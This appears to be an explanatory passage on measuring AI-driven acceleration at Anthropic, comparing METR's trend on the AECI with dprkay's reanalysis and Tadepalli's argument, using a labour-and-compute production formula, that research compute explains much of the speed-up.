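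METR's chart shows recent models gaining about 29 points a year on the AECI. dprkay redrew it and found that the data also fit well if scores jumped once with Anthropic's larger Mythos models and then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before. One unusually large model can score far above its predecessors even if training compute is growing no faster than before. dprkay thinks METR may have ruled out compute only as the cause of the steeper slope, not of the jump.

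Training compute is also a small part of what a laboratory uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

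Doubling both research labour and compute doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, because researchers lack the compute to test all their ideas. Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double progress through labour alone. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%.

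The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this particular equation. The argument also depends on Anthropic having expanded its research compute in step with its researchers' output. Its total spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year, but part of that went to higher prices and to serving customers. Testing Tadepalli's claim would require monthly records of the compute Anthropic's researchers used for experiments, along with the AECI scores of the resulting models.
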